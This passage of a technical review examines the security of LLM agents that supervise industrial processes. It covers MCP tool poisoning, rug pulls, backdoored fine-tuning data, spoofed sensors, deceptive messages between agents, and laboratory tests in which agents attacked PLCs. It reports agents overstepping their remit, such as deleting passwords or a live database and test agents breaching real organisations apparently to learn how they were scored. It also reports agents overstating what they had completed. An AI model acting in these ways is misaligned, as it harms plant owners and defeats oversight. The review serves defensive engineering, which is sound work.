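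The simplest way to check a sensor's reading is to compare it with a second sensor's. With three sensors, a program can use the middle value, so that one false reading can't push the result beyond the other two. This works only if an attacker can't reach all the sensors at once. Three thermometers give little protection against someone who can edit the historian that stores all three readings, so the comparison should happen before the readings reach it.

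*LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) describes a method that uses process documents to identify which measurements can credibly support one another. Before any prediction, the method checks each reading against a reference built from the others. It targets biased, delayed and stale readings that still look plausible.

Timestamps help protect against replayed and delayed readings. The device that takes the measurement should add the timestamp, because a gateway that stamps readings on arrival will make an old one look new. The program around the model should then reject any reading that is too old and tell the model that no current value exists. If it silently supplies the last known value, the agent may treat a two-hour-old temperature as current.

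An attacker who can change a reading can often change its timestamp too, unless the message carries a cryptographic signature or similar protection. Many older plant protocols provide no such protection. Shrestha and colleagues recommend validating signatures and tracing where data came from, but did not implement either in their simulation.

Network monitoring may detect false measurements whose values look normal. Kim and colleagues distinguish detectors that analyse sensor and actuator data from those that analyse industrial protocol traffic. The first kind could miss a replayed temperature that the second kind detects from a duplicate or badly timed message.

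A physical model is harder to fool because it connects several measurements. For the tank, a basic one is:

change in stored heat = heat from steam − heat lost to the room

At a steady temperature, the two terms on the right are equal. Heat loss is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the tank and the room. In a 20 °C room, holding the tank at 78 °C therefore takes 58 ÷ 50, or 1.16, times as much steam as holding it at 70 °C.

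Suppose an attacker lowers the reading sent to the PLC by 0.1 °C every minute. The PLC compensates, and after 80 minutes the tank is at about 78 °C while the screen still shows 70 °C. No single step looks suspicious, but the steam meter now shows about 16% more than it should for 70 °C. Damaged insulation could have the same effect, so the mismatch is a reason to inspect the tank but doesn't prove an attack. To hide the mismatch, the attacker would also have to falsify the steam meter reading.

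*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) uses a time-series model to predict how an LLM's proposed actions would affect a water-treatment process, but any prediction that starts from a false reading can lead to the wrong action being approved.

### Attacks that only need to stop the agent

Strict checks create another opening for denial of service. An attacker who can't cause a wrong decision may still be able to trigger the checks so often that the agent becomes useless. Arunkumar and colleagues tried this attack on their own monitor and forced it to send 96.1% of cases to a person. They point out that such an attack is easy to notice and suggest limiting how many cases each machine can send, but they offer no other defence.

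People then have to handle the cases and may start approving them without looking closely. The plant therefore needs a way to keep running without the agent. For the tank, the plant could use the recipe's setpoint of 70 °C while a technician checks the temperature with an instrument that isn't connected to the network.

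## Vetting the agent's tools, models and fellow agents

A handheld thermometer can expose a false temperature, but not a problem in the software behind the tank agent. The plant probably wrote little of that software. The model usually comes from an AI company, and some tools come from equipment vendors or public repositories. Other agents that send messages to the tank agent may belong to other departments or firms. Any of these could influence what the tank agent does, even when the plant's own documents and sensors are accurate.

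### How a tool's description steers the model

When an MCP client connects to a server, it requests a list of tools and receives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a description of the inputs. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, explain that MCP puts no limit on the length or content of these descriptions, and that development frameworks copy them word for word into the model's prompt. The model needs the descriptions to choose a tool, but it reads them alongside its instructions. An attacker who writes a description can therefore use it to inject malicious instructions, an attack called tool poisoning.

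Suppose the plant adds a free MCP server that looks up the properties of liquids. Its description also includes the false claim that historian temperatures for this tank read 8 degrees too high. The model receives that claim on every run, even if it never calls the tool, and may propose 78 °C for a 70 °C recipe. The historian and its server work correctly throughout. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls it a puppet attack when one server's description corrupts the use of another server's tools. Users may not notice because the client program often shows them only a shortened description.

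A description can also change after someone has approved it. In a "rug pull", a provider offers a harmless server, waits until people rely on it, and then alters it. MCP doesn't forbid this. Song and colleagues point out that two common launch commands fetch the server again each time it starts, so a new description can arrive without anyone choosing to install an update.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often public servers change. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network address, and 40.6% had done so while their identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes could be harmless rewording, but 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name, which is more worrying. The public registry doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether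 a tool's description has changed. Popularity is also a poor guide to safety, because a server's number of GitHub stars was only weakly related to its security.

### Eight classes of weakness

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) sorts MCP's security weaknesses into eight classes. The plant examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Class | What goes wrong | Possible case in a plant |
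|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning | Tool descriptions contain hidden instructions | A lookup tool's description alters the proposed setpoint |
| Prompt injection | Documents or other content contain instructions | A supplier's data sheet redirects a tool call |
| Unauthorised context injection | An installer or update adds or replaces tools | A setup program adds a second setpoint tool |
| Data leakage | A tool exposes files, credentials or session details | A log reader returns the recipe for a product |
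| Cross-session contamination | Bad content from one task persists into others | Last week's false summary shapes today's batch |
| Supply-chain and model-switch attacks | A trusted server changes, or an impostor takes its place | A vendor's server starts to return altered limits |
| Protocol abuse and name collisions | Two tools share a name, or a server accepts forged messages | The agent calls the wrong "read temperature" |
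| Denial of service | Repeated calls exhaust computing power or money | The agent queries the historian until it stops responding |

This is a useful checklist, but it doesn't show which weaknesses are common. The evidence for its eight classes also overlaps, since one analysis by Guo and colleagues supports six of them.

Many MCP servers lack basic access control. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested MCP servers on the public internet and found that 91.8% had no OAuth layer, a standard means of checking what a caller may do, and that 687 tools would run operating-system commands without any access control. A plant's server should not be reachable from the internet, but missing access control would still be serious inside the plant if the PLC behind the server also accepts commands from anyone.

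### What the attack tests measured

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 development set-ups. They gave each agent a legitimate server and a malicious one, then recorded what the software did as well as what the model wrote. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 tests, or 22.9%.

In 64.9% of those successes, the strongest evidence was that the agent's program had issued the attacker's tool call. In another 23.0%, the program had contacted the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12.1%, the server had received the secret it was meant to steal. Confirmed theft therefore occurred in fewer than 3% of all tests. In a plant, however, the tool call alone may be enough, because a call that writes a setpoint can move a steam valve without contacting an outside server.

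Attack success rates depended mainly on the model, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Nine of the 12 set-ups had rates between 23% and 26%, and none contained a deliberate defence. The two set-ups with the lowest rates, 4.6% and 16.6%, had features that happened to block some attacks, such as a rule against duplicate tool names. A scanner that searched descriptions for suspicious patterns caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Four vendors rejected all five vulnerability reports that Shaikh and Montaruli filed, so a plant shouldn't assume that someone further up the supply chain is dealing with the problem.

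More capable models are not reliably safer. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that they were often easier to exploit in the MCPTox benchmark. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, when attacks on five models succeeded about 66% of the time on average. Attacks succeeded least often against Llama 3.1 70B (28.9%), mainly because it was poor at using tools. The low attack success rates for some recent Claude models show that a capable model can also resist attacks, but a plant has to test the model it intends to use.

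Human inspection did little to catch malicious servers in a study by Song and colleagues. They submitted a test server to three public directories and openly described its malicious design in the documentation. All three accepted it, and one labelled it safe. When 20 volunteers chose servers for a travel-planning agent, 15 picked at least one malicious server. After the volunteers learned that four of the 13 servers were malicious, only one found all four.

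Most acceptance tests for agents are short. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that simple tool poisoning loses much of its effect as a task continues, but that an attacker can make the effect last. A short test could therefore be misleading about how an agent will behave on long jobs.

### A proposed secure version of MCP

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding five security measures to the protocol. The last column of the table lists problems that would remain even if each measure worked as intended.

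| Measure | What it would do for the tank | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of approved components, with version history | Reveal that a tool's description has changed | Someone still has to judge whether the description is true |
| Authentication of both sides | Stop a fake server from posing as the historian | A genuine server may have a hostile or hacked owner |
| Record of who requested each call and through which agents | Trace a setpoint change to the shift operator | A hijacked agent may be working for a real operator |
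| Policy engine that permits, refuses or limits each call | Refuse a high-risk change that no verified person requested | A wrong setpoint may satisfy every rule |
| Signed log of calls and decisions | Help investigators find the tool that caused a bad batch | The batch is already spoiled |

These measures would be improvements, particularly for older plants whose controllers can't distinguish between callers. Hou and colleagues match the measures to 26 risks, but they support the match with reasoning and a worked example about sales data, not with attacks on a working system. Adding the measures to existing MCP software is still on their roadmap.

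A narrower proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, deals with later changes. As Gaire and colleagues describe it, the provider signs each tool definition, the client checks the signature when it loads and calls the tool, and any functional change requires fresh approval. But a signature on a definition doesn't show what the server's code does, so a provider could change the numbers the tool returns without changing the definition.

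A plant can get part of this protection without a new protocol. It can save the descriptions it approved, run a fixed copy of each server on its own network, and refuse to start the agent if a description differs. Fixed copies don't get security updates automatically, so someone has to review and install them. That should be easier than patching a PLC if the plant can run without the agent for an hour.

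### Models that change or carry hidden faults

The model is harder to inspect than a tool description. Developers can adapt a general model to a plant by fine-tuning it, or training it further on the plant's own examples. Xia's tests showed that this can work well, but it also gives anyone who can write those examples some influence over the model.

Maintenance logs are a likely source of training data. Chigullapally and colleagues describe a factory with five years of logs in which technicians used different words for the same pump failure, and a language model that can link those descriptions. If someone had repeatedly paired a symptom with the wrong repair in the logs, fine-tuning could teach the model that false connection. Deleting the entries afterwards would not remove it from the model, so the plant would have to return to an earlier version of the model or retrain on clean data.

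An attacker could also make the fault depend on a trigger, such as an unusual part number. The model would then behave normally in every test that didn't include the trigger. Even if the trigger occurs naturally in one batch in 1,000, the chance that it appears in 300 independent test batches is only

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

If the attacker chooses a trigger phrase that nobody else uses, ordinary test data will never contain it. Zhou and colleagues cite attacks that hide triggers in an agent's memory or document store, where an inspector can at least read the text. No known published study has tested fine-tuning an industrial LLM on a poisoned maintenance log, so the likelihood of success in a plant is unknown. The practical precautions are to record who wrote each training example, keep the training set, and hold back a set of cases that engineers have checked by hand.

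A cloud model can change without any attack, because the provider may update it and keep the same name. The plant's earlier tests then apply to a model it no longer uses. Even models from the same company can respond differently to attacks. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 attacks and fell for eight, while Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an attack in words and then carried it out. A plant can ask for a fixed model version, advance notice of its retirement, and time to repeat the tests. It can also run a small set of saved cases every day and stop using the agent if the answers change. Those cases will catch a broad change in behaviour but will probably miss one that appears only rarely.

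Using a cloud model also sends plant data off site. The agent resends the accumulated text at each step, so one question about an overheated batch may send the provider the recipe, temperature record and technicians' notes several times. Hou and colleagues propose labeling each tool with rules on whether its results may be stored, used to train models or kept in an agent's memory. These labels help only if the recipient obeys them. Leaving out data the model doesn't need, such as product and customer names, is safer.

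Running the model on the plant's own computers avoids unannounced updates and routine transfers of data. But the plant then has to maintain the model, and tests by Watson and colleagues suggest that models small enough to run on a modest server may be easier to attack.

### PLC code written by an LLM

An LLM can also write PLC code that becomes part of the plant and may run for years without the model. Some faults appear only during particular scans (single passes of the PLC's cycle).

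*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) describes a program written by GPT-4o that copied four stored bits in the wrong order, so a new value passed through all four at once. If those bits tracked a faulty part past four stations, a machine could reject the wrong part even though the code compiled without errors. The paper introduces a benchmark of 301 programming tasks that compares each program's outputs with those of a hidden reference program after every scan. Checking only selected scans can miss wrong outputs between them.

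Formal verification can find faults that testing misses. In one form, model checking, software searches the states a program can reach for any that break a stated rule. For the tank, a rule might be that the steam valve never opens when the tank is empty. If a rare sequence of inputs could open the valve on an empty tank, the checker can find that sequence before it happens. *Trace2ST* (2026), which uses an LLM to reconstruct PLC code from recorded inputs and outputs, cites both PLCverif, a model checker for PLC programs, and Agents4PLC, in which LLM agents write code and verify it in a loop.

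The same approach can help find sabotage such as a logic bomb, which is malicious code that waits for a particular condition. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) combines formal verification with a search for inputs that would trigger such code. But a checker can only enforce the rules it has, so if no rule links the setpoint to the recipe, code that holds a 70 °C batch at 78 °C will pass. Verification also doesn't cover later changes to the program, so engineers need to confirm that the PLC is running the version they checked.

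There appears to be no published security test of LLM-written PLC code. *PLCBench* lists research that uses LLMs to generate and verify PLC programs, test PLCs and create attacks, but a security test would examine how the generated code responds to hostile input. For example, code that accepts a new setpoint from any computer on the network, without checking that the value is in range, could still pass every functional test because the testers would send only sensible values.

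Until such tests exist, correct behaviour on a benchmark is no evidence that the code is secure. An engineer should review it like code from an unknown contractor, paying particular attention to which variables other computers can write and what happens when a value is missing or out of range. The engineer should also write the verification rules independently, because an LLM that writes both the code and the rules may omit the same case from both.

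### False messages between agents

Suppose a plant has three agents. The maintenance agent reads the contractor's false note about the temperature sensor, tells the scheduling agent to run the next batch at 78 °C, and tells the quality agent to expect high readings. The quality agent then treats the overheated batch as normal. The scheduling and quality agents have not seen the note, only confident messages from the agent responsible for maintenance.

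The attacker has influenced three agents by deceiving one. Encryption and authentication wouldn't help, because the message did come from the maintenance agent. A majority vote wouldn't help either if all three agents rely on the same claim. The danger is greater in designs like the simulated factory of Köhle and colleagues, where messages between agents of equal rank arrive in the same form as a user's request.

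*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent reveals more to another agent that it trusts. In each exchange, one agent held sensitive information and another asked for help with a task. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, partly through role descriptions such as "you trust Jay very much". They ran 1,488 exchanges across 19 scenarios about businesses, deep-sea archaeology and a Mars colony.

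Their main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of exchanges in which the answer contained more than the task required. A second measure, authorisation drift, is the variance of this rate across the three trust levels. High drift means that exposure depends strongly on trust. The table gives the results for four models in the same development framework.

| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust | Drift |
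|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.027 |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.078 |

Exposure can be high even when drift is low. When DeepSeek ran in another framework, AutoGen, drift fell to 0.007, but only because exposure was already 38% at low trust and rose to 56% at high trust.

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. One divided the sensitive information among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. At high trust, this reduced exposure from 71% to 38% for Llama and from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek. At low trust, it increased exposure from 5% to 15% for Llama and from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek, partly because the measure counted the extra messages as slight exposure. The other added a guardian agent that checked answers before release, which reduced the high-trust rates to 36% for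 Llama and 40% for DeepSeek.

The paper also claims that trust makes agents more successful at their tasks, but the evidence is doubtful. The success rates it reports for Llama are identical to the exposure rates. In some scenarios, the task was to obtain the secret, so success and exposure could be the same event. In one scenario, an employee asks for a warehouse password to rescue gold from a fire, and a sensible manager might well share it.

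### How far the trust results apply to a factory

The results apply most directly to confidential information. A quality agent may need to check with the scheduling agent whether a batch stayed within its temperature limits. A yes or no is enough, but if the scheduling agent trusts the quality agent too much, it might send the whole recipe. The plant can prevent this by giving each agent access only to the data it needs, so that an agent that doesn't need the recipe can't reveal it.

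The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to factories. None of the scenarios was set in one, and the agents had no tools, network access or memory. The agents were also told how much to trust each other, whereas factory agents might infer trust from job titles or past messages. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

More importantly, the study measured what an agent reveals, not whether it accepts a false message as true. The risk with the maintenance agent's claim about the sensor is that another agent will accept it. High trust could plausibly increase that risk too, but these figures don't show by how much. The experiment by He and colleagues that Baek and colleagues reviewed is closer to this case because it altered messages between agents, though it wasn't in a factory either.

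Exposure was 41% in unexpected or urgent situations, compared with 20% when someone impersonated another person. Plants have real emergencies, and an attacker can imitate their urgency. A factory test should therefore include false messages about leaks, failed sensors and imminent shutdowns, and check whether the receiving agent changes its action.

For the tank, the scheduling agent should receive the original note along with the maintenance agent's claim, and get the recipe's setpoint directly from the production management system. The maintenance agent may be the best source on whether a sensor needs attention, but that doesn't give it the authority to set the temperature of the next batch.

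## Allowing for errors and overreach without an attacker

The tank agent can propose 78 °C for a 70 °C recipe even when every note, reading and tool is accurate, because LLMs make mistakes on their own. The operator sees the same wrong number on the screen whether an error or an attack caused it.

### How an agent fails on its own

LLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things that are false. In a plant, an invented fact is usually more dangerous than an invented tool, because the program around the model returns an error when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. An invented temperature limit for a seal produces no error and can influence the next setpoint.

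Agents can make similar mistakes with units. If a data sheet says to store an additive at 68 °F (20 °C), an agent that loses the unit could propose 68 °C, which would pass a range check because it is a normal temperature for the tank. An agent can also misread the state of the equipment, for example by assuming that a valve closed because it sent the command.

An LLM agent can act differently in the same situation from one run to the next. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, simulated five faults in a small mixing plant, ten times each. When the fault was a worn pump, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in five runs and failed in five, mostly because it switched on the main pump when the recovery plan did not call for it. Across all five faults, it responded correctly in 41 of the 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini did so in all 50. The paper's totals are 51 and 60 out of 60, which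 probably include ten runs without a fault.

Drift is harder to notice because each step can look reasonable. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes a case from a simulated chemical plant. The model GLM-5.2 correctly identified a problem and activated the right protection. It then changed its diagnosis to a fault that did not exist, and its further corrections forced the plant to shut down. A checking program had approved every action because it evaluated each one separately.

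### Security risk or reliability fault

Shrestha and colleagues list unpredictable behaviour as a security risk, alongside prompt injection and denial of service. One reason is that an agent that acts outside its remit has broken the plant's access rules, whatever the cause. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such actions as an authorisation problem, since an agent can complete its task and still do damage through a step the user never allowed.

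Some safety engineers would call these events reliability faults, because nobody intended them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes this approach and borrows four measures from safety-critical engineering: whether a system behaves the same way each time, how well it copes with changed conditions, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how severe its failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, so a low failure rate alone can be misleading.

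The label matters when someone relies on a failure rate. If the tank agent gets one batch in 1,000 wrong by accident, a plant that makes 500 batches a year can expect one bad batch every two years. An attacker who learns what triggers the error might cause it in every batch. The plant can therefore use the accidental rate to estimate ordinary losses, but not the losses an attacker could cause. It can record an error as a reliability fault and still investigate whether someone could cause it deliberately.

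### Hidden faults in a simulated factory

In the October 2026 study by Köhle and colleagues, three arrangements of agents succeeded in 87% to 93% of runs overall, but nearly all the failures came from three tasks in which something was wrong with the factory. All the agents used Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on a local workstation. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agents completed the order.

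| Task | Coordinator with specialists | Equal agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of ordinary order, including refills and rework | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two orders at once | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| One assembly station has only defective blocks | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| One assembly station reports success but places no blocks | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Conveyor reports success but does not move the plate | 100 | 50 | 40 |

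No arrangement was best at everything. The coordinator could see the whole conveyor and always found a way round the blocked section, but it usually failed to switch stations when the blocks were defective. In the failed runs, it sent work back and forth between assembly and inspection for about 1,050 seconds on average before timing out. Its two successful runs took 258 and 292 tool calls, whereas an agent that already knew about the defect would have needed about 18. A real factory would also lose machine time and material in such a loop.

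The single agent did better when it was given the factory's current state before each reply. Without that information, its overall solve rate fell from 93% to 88%, and its solve rate on the conveyor fault fell from 40% to 20%. It had to infer the state from its own past actions, so it could not tell a broken conveyor from its own mistake.

Maintenance agents have done worse. *AssetOpsBench* (2025) tests whether agents can answer questions about industrial equipment from sensor data, failure records and work orders. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that GPT-4 completed 91 of 139 tasks, or about 65%, and that GPT-4.1, which topped the published leaderboard, scored about the same. Newer models may do better. An automated review of about 881 run records in *AssetOpsBench* found 160 cases of poor recovery from an error and 122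 in which the agent overstated what it had completed. Joo and Kim's agents also overstated what they had completed when working on real equipment.

### From two heaters to a chemical plant

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, July 2025) presents an early framework for running a process with LLM agents. One agent proposes an action, a simulation predicts the result, and a validator accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, another agent rewrites the prompt and the cycle repeats. If no attempt passes, a conventional fallback or a human operator takes over.

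In the first of two tests, the agents had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation through a diagram of up to 25 states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five retries, but a small Llama model solved only 30% of the largest diagrams. A standard search algorithm would find the shortest route every time, so the result is better evidence of the models' ability than of any need to use them for this task.

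The other test used two small laboratory heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. The model set each heater's power for 30 seconds at a time to keep their average temperature at a target. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5's average error was 35% larger than that of an ordinary PID controller. On a simulated copy, GPT-3.5's error was nearly three times the PID controller's, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times. The abstract describes the performance as similar to PID, which overstates these results.

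Some of the errors came from bad physics. A model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and another calculation ignored heat losses. In one series of predictions, the predicted temperature was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds.

In most later work, the LLM supervised the controllers. Vyas and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor in which PID controllers ran the loops and the agent changed their setpoints after a fault. GPT-4.1-mini recovered from 28 of 30 faults and GPT-4o-mini from 23. When the cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four of ten runs. A fixed fallback took over after too many rejected proposals, so these failures did not necessarily endanger the simulated reactor.

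Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, instead trained a small model to follow an expert's heating rules. The trained model matched the rules in 91.5% of 15,000 simulated steps, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model in a smaller test. But the program that checked the model already had the correct action from those rules and used it whenever the model kept failing, so a plant with such rules could run them without an LLM.

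Alhazmi's 2026 test is the most favourable to LLMs. It ran 13 scenarios three times each on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. With the basic controllers alone, the plant shut down in 15 of the 39 runs. Claude Sonnet 5, set to reason at length, kept the plant within its limits in all 39, and still did so when Alhazmi removed the program that checked the model's actions. Across four set-ups with three models, three of 156 runs ended in a shutdown.

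Alhazmi concludes that these results contradict the view that LLMs are too unpredictable to rely on above a safety-critical loop. The results are good evidence against that view as a blanket claim, but they fall well short of proving an agent safe. Even if the 39 runs were independent, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%, and the runs were not fully independent because they repeated 13 scenarios. The test also included no faulty sensors. A simple table of fixed rules kept the plant running just as well, but it identified the cause of only 2 of the 15 dangerous disturbances, whereas Claude identified all 15.

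The models also intervened in 42 of the 60 runs in which they should have done nothing. Only one of those runs ended in a shutdown. Even harmless interventions could be a security problem, though, because operators who see the agent make needless changes every day may overlook a malicious one.

### Response time and loop speed

The studies measure time differently, so the table states what each figure covers.

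| Source | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hatami and colleagues | One cycle of an electricity grid protection relay | 4 milliseconds |
| Alhazmi | One cycle of the simulated chemical plant's controllers | 36 seconds |
| Vyas and colleagues | One call to the model | About 2 to 3 seconds |
| Vyas and colleagues | A whole recovery run | 33 to 52 seconds on average |
| Wang and colleagues | One decision by the small trained model, with retries | 3.84 seconds on average |
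| Vyas and Mercangöz | One decision on the real heaters, with retries | 34 seconds on average, 11 to 73 in all |
| Köhle and colleagues | A whole production order | 163 to 353 seconds on average |

On the real heaters, the average decision took longer than the 30 seconds it was supposed to cover. The temperatures kept changing while the model worked, so its information was out of date and it needed more retries. Wang and colleagues' small model is much faster, at 3.84 seconds, but that is still nearly 1,000 times as long as the relay's cycle.

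Some decisions leave plenty of time for a model that takes a minute to reply. In one of Alhazmi's runs, an alarm sounded 2.9 hours after the start, and without an LLM, the plant shut down at about 6 hours. The simulation used a fixed three-minute delay before each action took effect and left out the model's response time, so it does not show the effect of a slow or failed connection.

If the tank warms by 1 °C per minute, a 34-second delay allows a rise of about 0.6 °C. That hardly matters for an agent that proposes a setpoint before each batch, because the PLC holds the temperature in the meantime, but it would matter if the plant relied on the agent to prevent overheating. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a use that avoids the problem. An LLM helps choose the constants in the PID formula, tests determine whether they are kept, and the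 controller then runs without waiting for the model.

### Using more access than the task needs

An agent can also do its job correctly and then go further than anyone asked. Qu and colleagues tested this with 500 harmless tasks for coding agents. In one, a user asked the agent to tidy a folder that held some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of the four products they tested deleted the passwords.

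Over about 7,500 runs, the rate of unauthorised actions depended heavily on the software around the model. It was 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues, and 5.4% to 27.7% in the three products that were more permissive. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. In one set of paired tests, Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs where the prompt spelled out what it could do, and in 17.1% of the runs without that text. A plant should therefore write down the agent's limits and test how it behaves when an operator's request leaves them out.

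*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models chose tools for tasks involving email, online shopping and files. The models failed 45.2% to 66.6% of the time, mostly by choosing tools outside the smallest set that would do the job. The scoring was strict, since one unnecessary tool was enough to fail, and the models only named the tools without running them. Still, the tank agent would face a similar choice if it had one tool to read the tank's temperature and another to export the whole historian, so leaving out the export tool is the safer design.

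Similar overreach has damaged real systems. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which a coding agent erased a company's live database and its backup during a routine migration.

AI developers have also failed to contain their own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

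None of these cases involved a factory. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic were also working on hacking tasks, so their behaviour can't be used to estimate how often a maintenance or setpoint agent would overstep. But the cases show that an agent may pursue its task beyond the systems its developers meant it to use, and that even specialist developers can be wrong about what it can reach. For the tank, an engineer should check during a planned outage whether the agent's computer can connect to the PLC, even if the network diagram shows no route between them.

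## Estimating the harm from an agent with controller access

If that check finds a route to the PLC, the plant has to estimate what an attacker could do with it. The attacker might hijack the plant's own agent, for example through a planted maintenance note, or run a separate agent from another computer on the plant's network. In recent laboratory tests, agents with such a route often disturbed the process, but there is much less evidence on whether they could cause lasting damage.

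### From a network connection to a physical effect

*PLCBench*, published in August 2026, provides the most detailed results. It connected four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulated processes. The PLCs ran real control programs, but software calculated the levels and temperatures, so nothing could break.

Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited process readings. It had one hour and 100 actions to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which stored values affected the process. Each of five models ran three times on every pairing of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs.

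A run counted as "sustained physical impact" only if the process met the harmful condition for 30 consecutive seconds. A rule-based program judged this from independent records and ignored the agent's claims. The last column of the table covers only runs in which the agent had already changed a value that affected the process.

| Simulated process | Harmful condition | Protection in the PLC's program | Runs that succeeded |
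|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | Level above 85% | Drains the tank at 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heater | Temperature above 130 °C | Cuts the heat above 135 °C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated mixing tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60 °C | Drains the tank at high level, but can leave the heater on | 19 of 34 |
| Four connected tanks | One upper tank above 85%, the other between 45% and 60% | Stops the pumps if an upper tank exceeds 95% | 11 of 33 |

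Overall, 75 of the 240 runs (31.3%) succeeded, but the models differed widely. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. Only GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once on all 16 pairings, though it succeeded all three times on only nine. The lower rates may not all reflect a lack of skill, because refusals counted as failures.

### Where the agents failed

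| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with a network route to the PLC | 240 | – |
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 | 49 |
| Read a value | 142 | 49 |
| Changed any value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 | 4 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

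Most of the early failures happened on two of the PLCs, where agents managed to read a value in only 12 of 60 runs on each. With one common connection to a software PLC instead, agents changed a value that affected the process in all 60 runs. Unfamiliar equipment therefore slows an agent down but is a poor substitute for access control.

Almost every agent that could read from a PLC could also write to it. The researchers had deliberately left the values writable, but many older plant protocols also accept commands without checking who sent them. The tank agent's "read only" grade offers very little protection if it consists of a direct connection to the PLC and an instruction not to change anything. Reading from the historian through an account that can't write is much safer.

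The later failures came from the process itself. Agents could push a temperature or level out of range but often could not keep it there against the control program's corrections. The four connected tanks were hardest because raising one level affected the others. But once the strongest model, GPT 5.5, had changed a value that mattered, it succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models combined.

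Newer models may do better still. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated office network in every completed run of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no industrial equipment and no security team to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat PLCBench's 31.3% as an upper limit.

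### Booz Allen's laboratory factory

PLCBench's agents started with a route to the PLC. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm, tested whether models could also find one. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes the firm's isolated laboratory in Virginia, which imitates a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, real controllers, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robotic arm.

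The models met the objective in all eight scenarios. In one, a model went from breaching the outer edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control and moved it. In a third, a model took over the operators' screens. It also found that one SCADA gateway already had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. An attacker who controlled that gateway would not need to break into the PLCs one by one.

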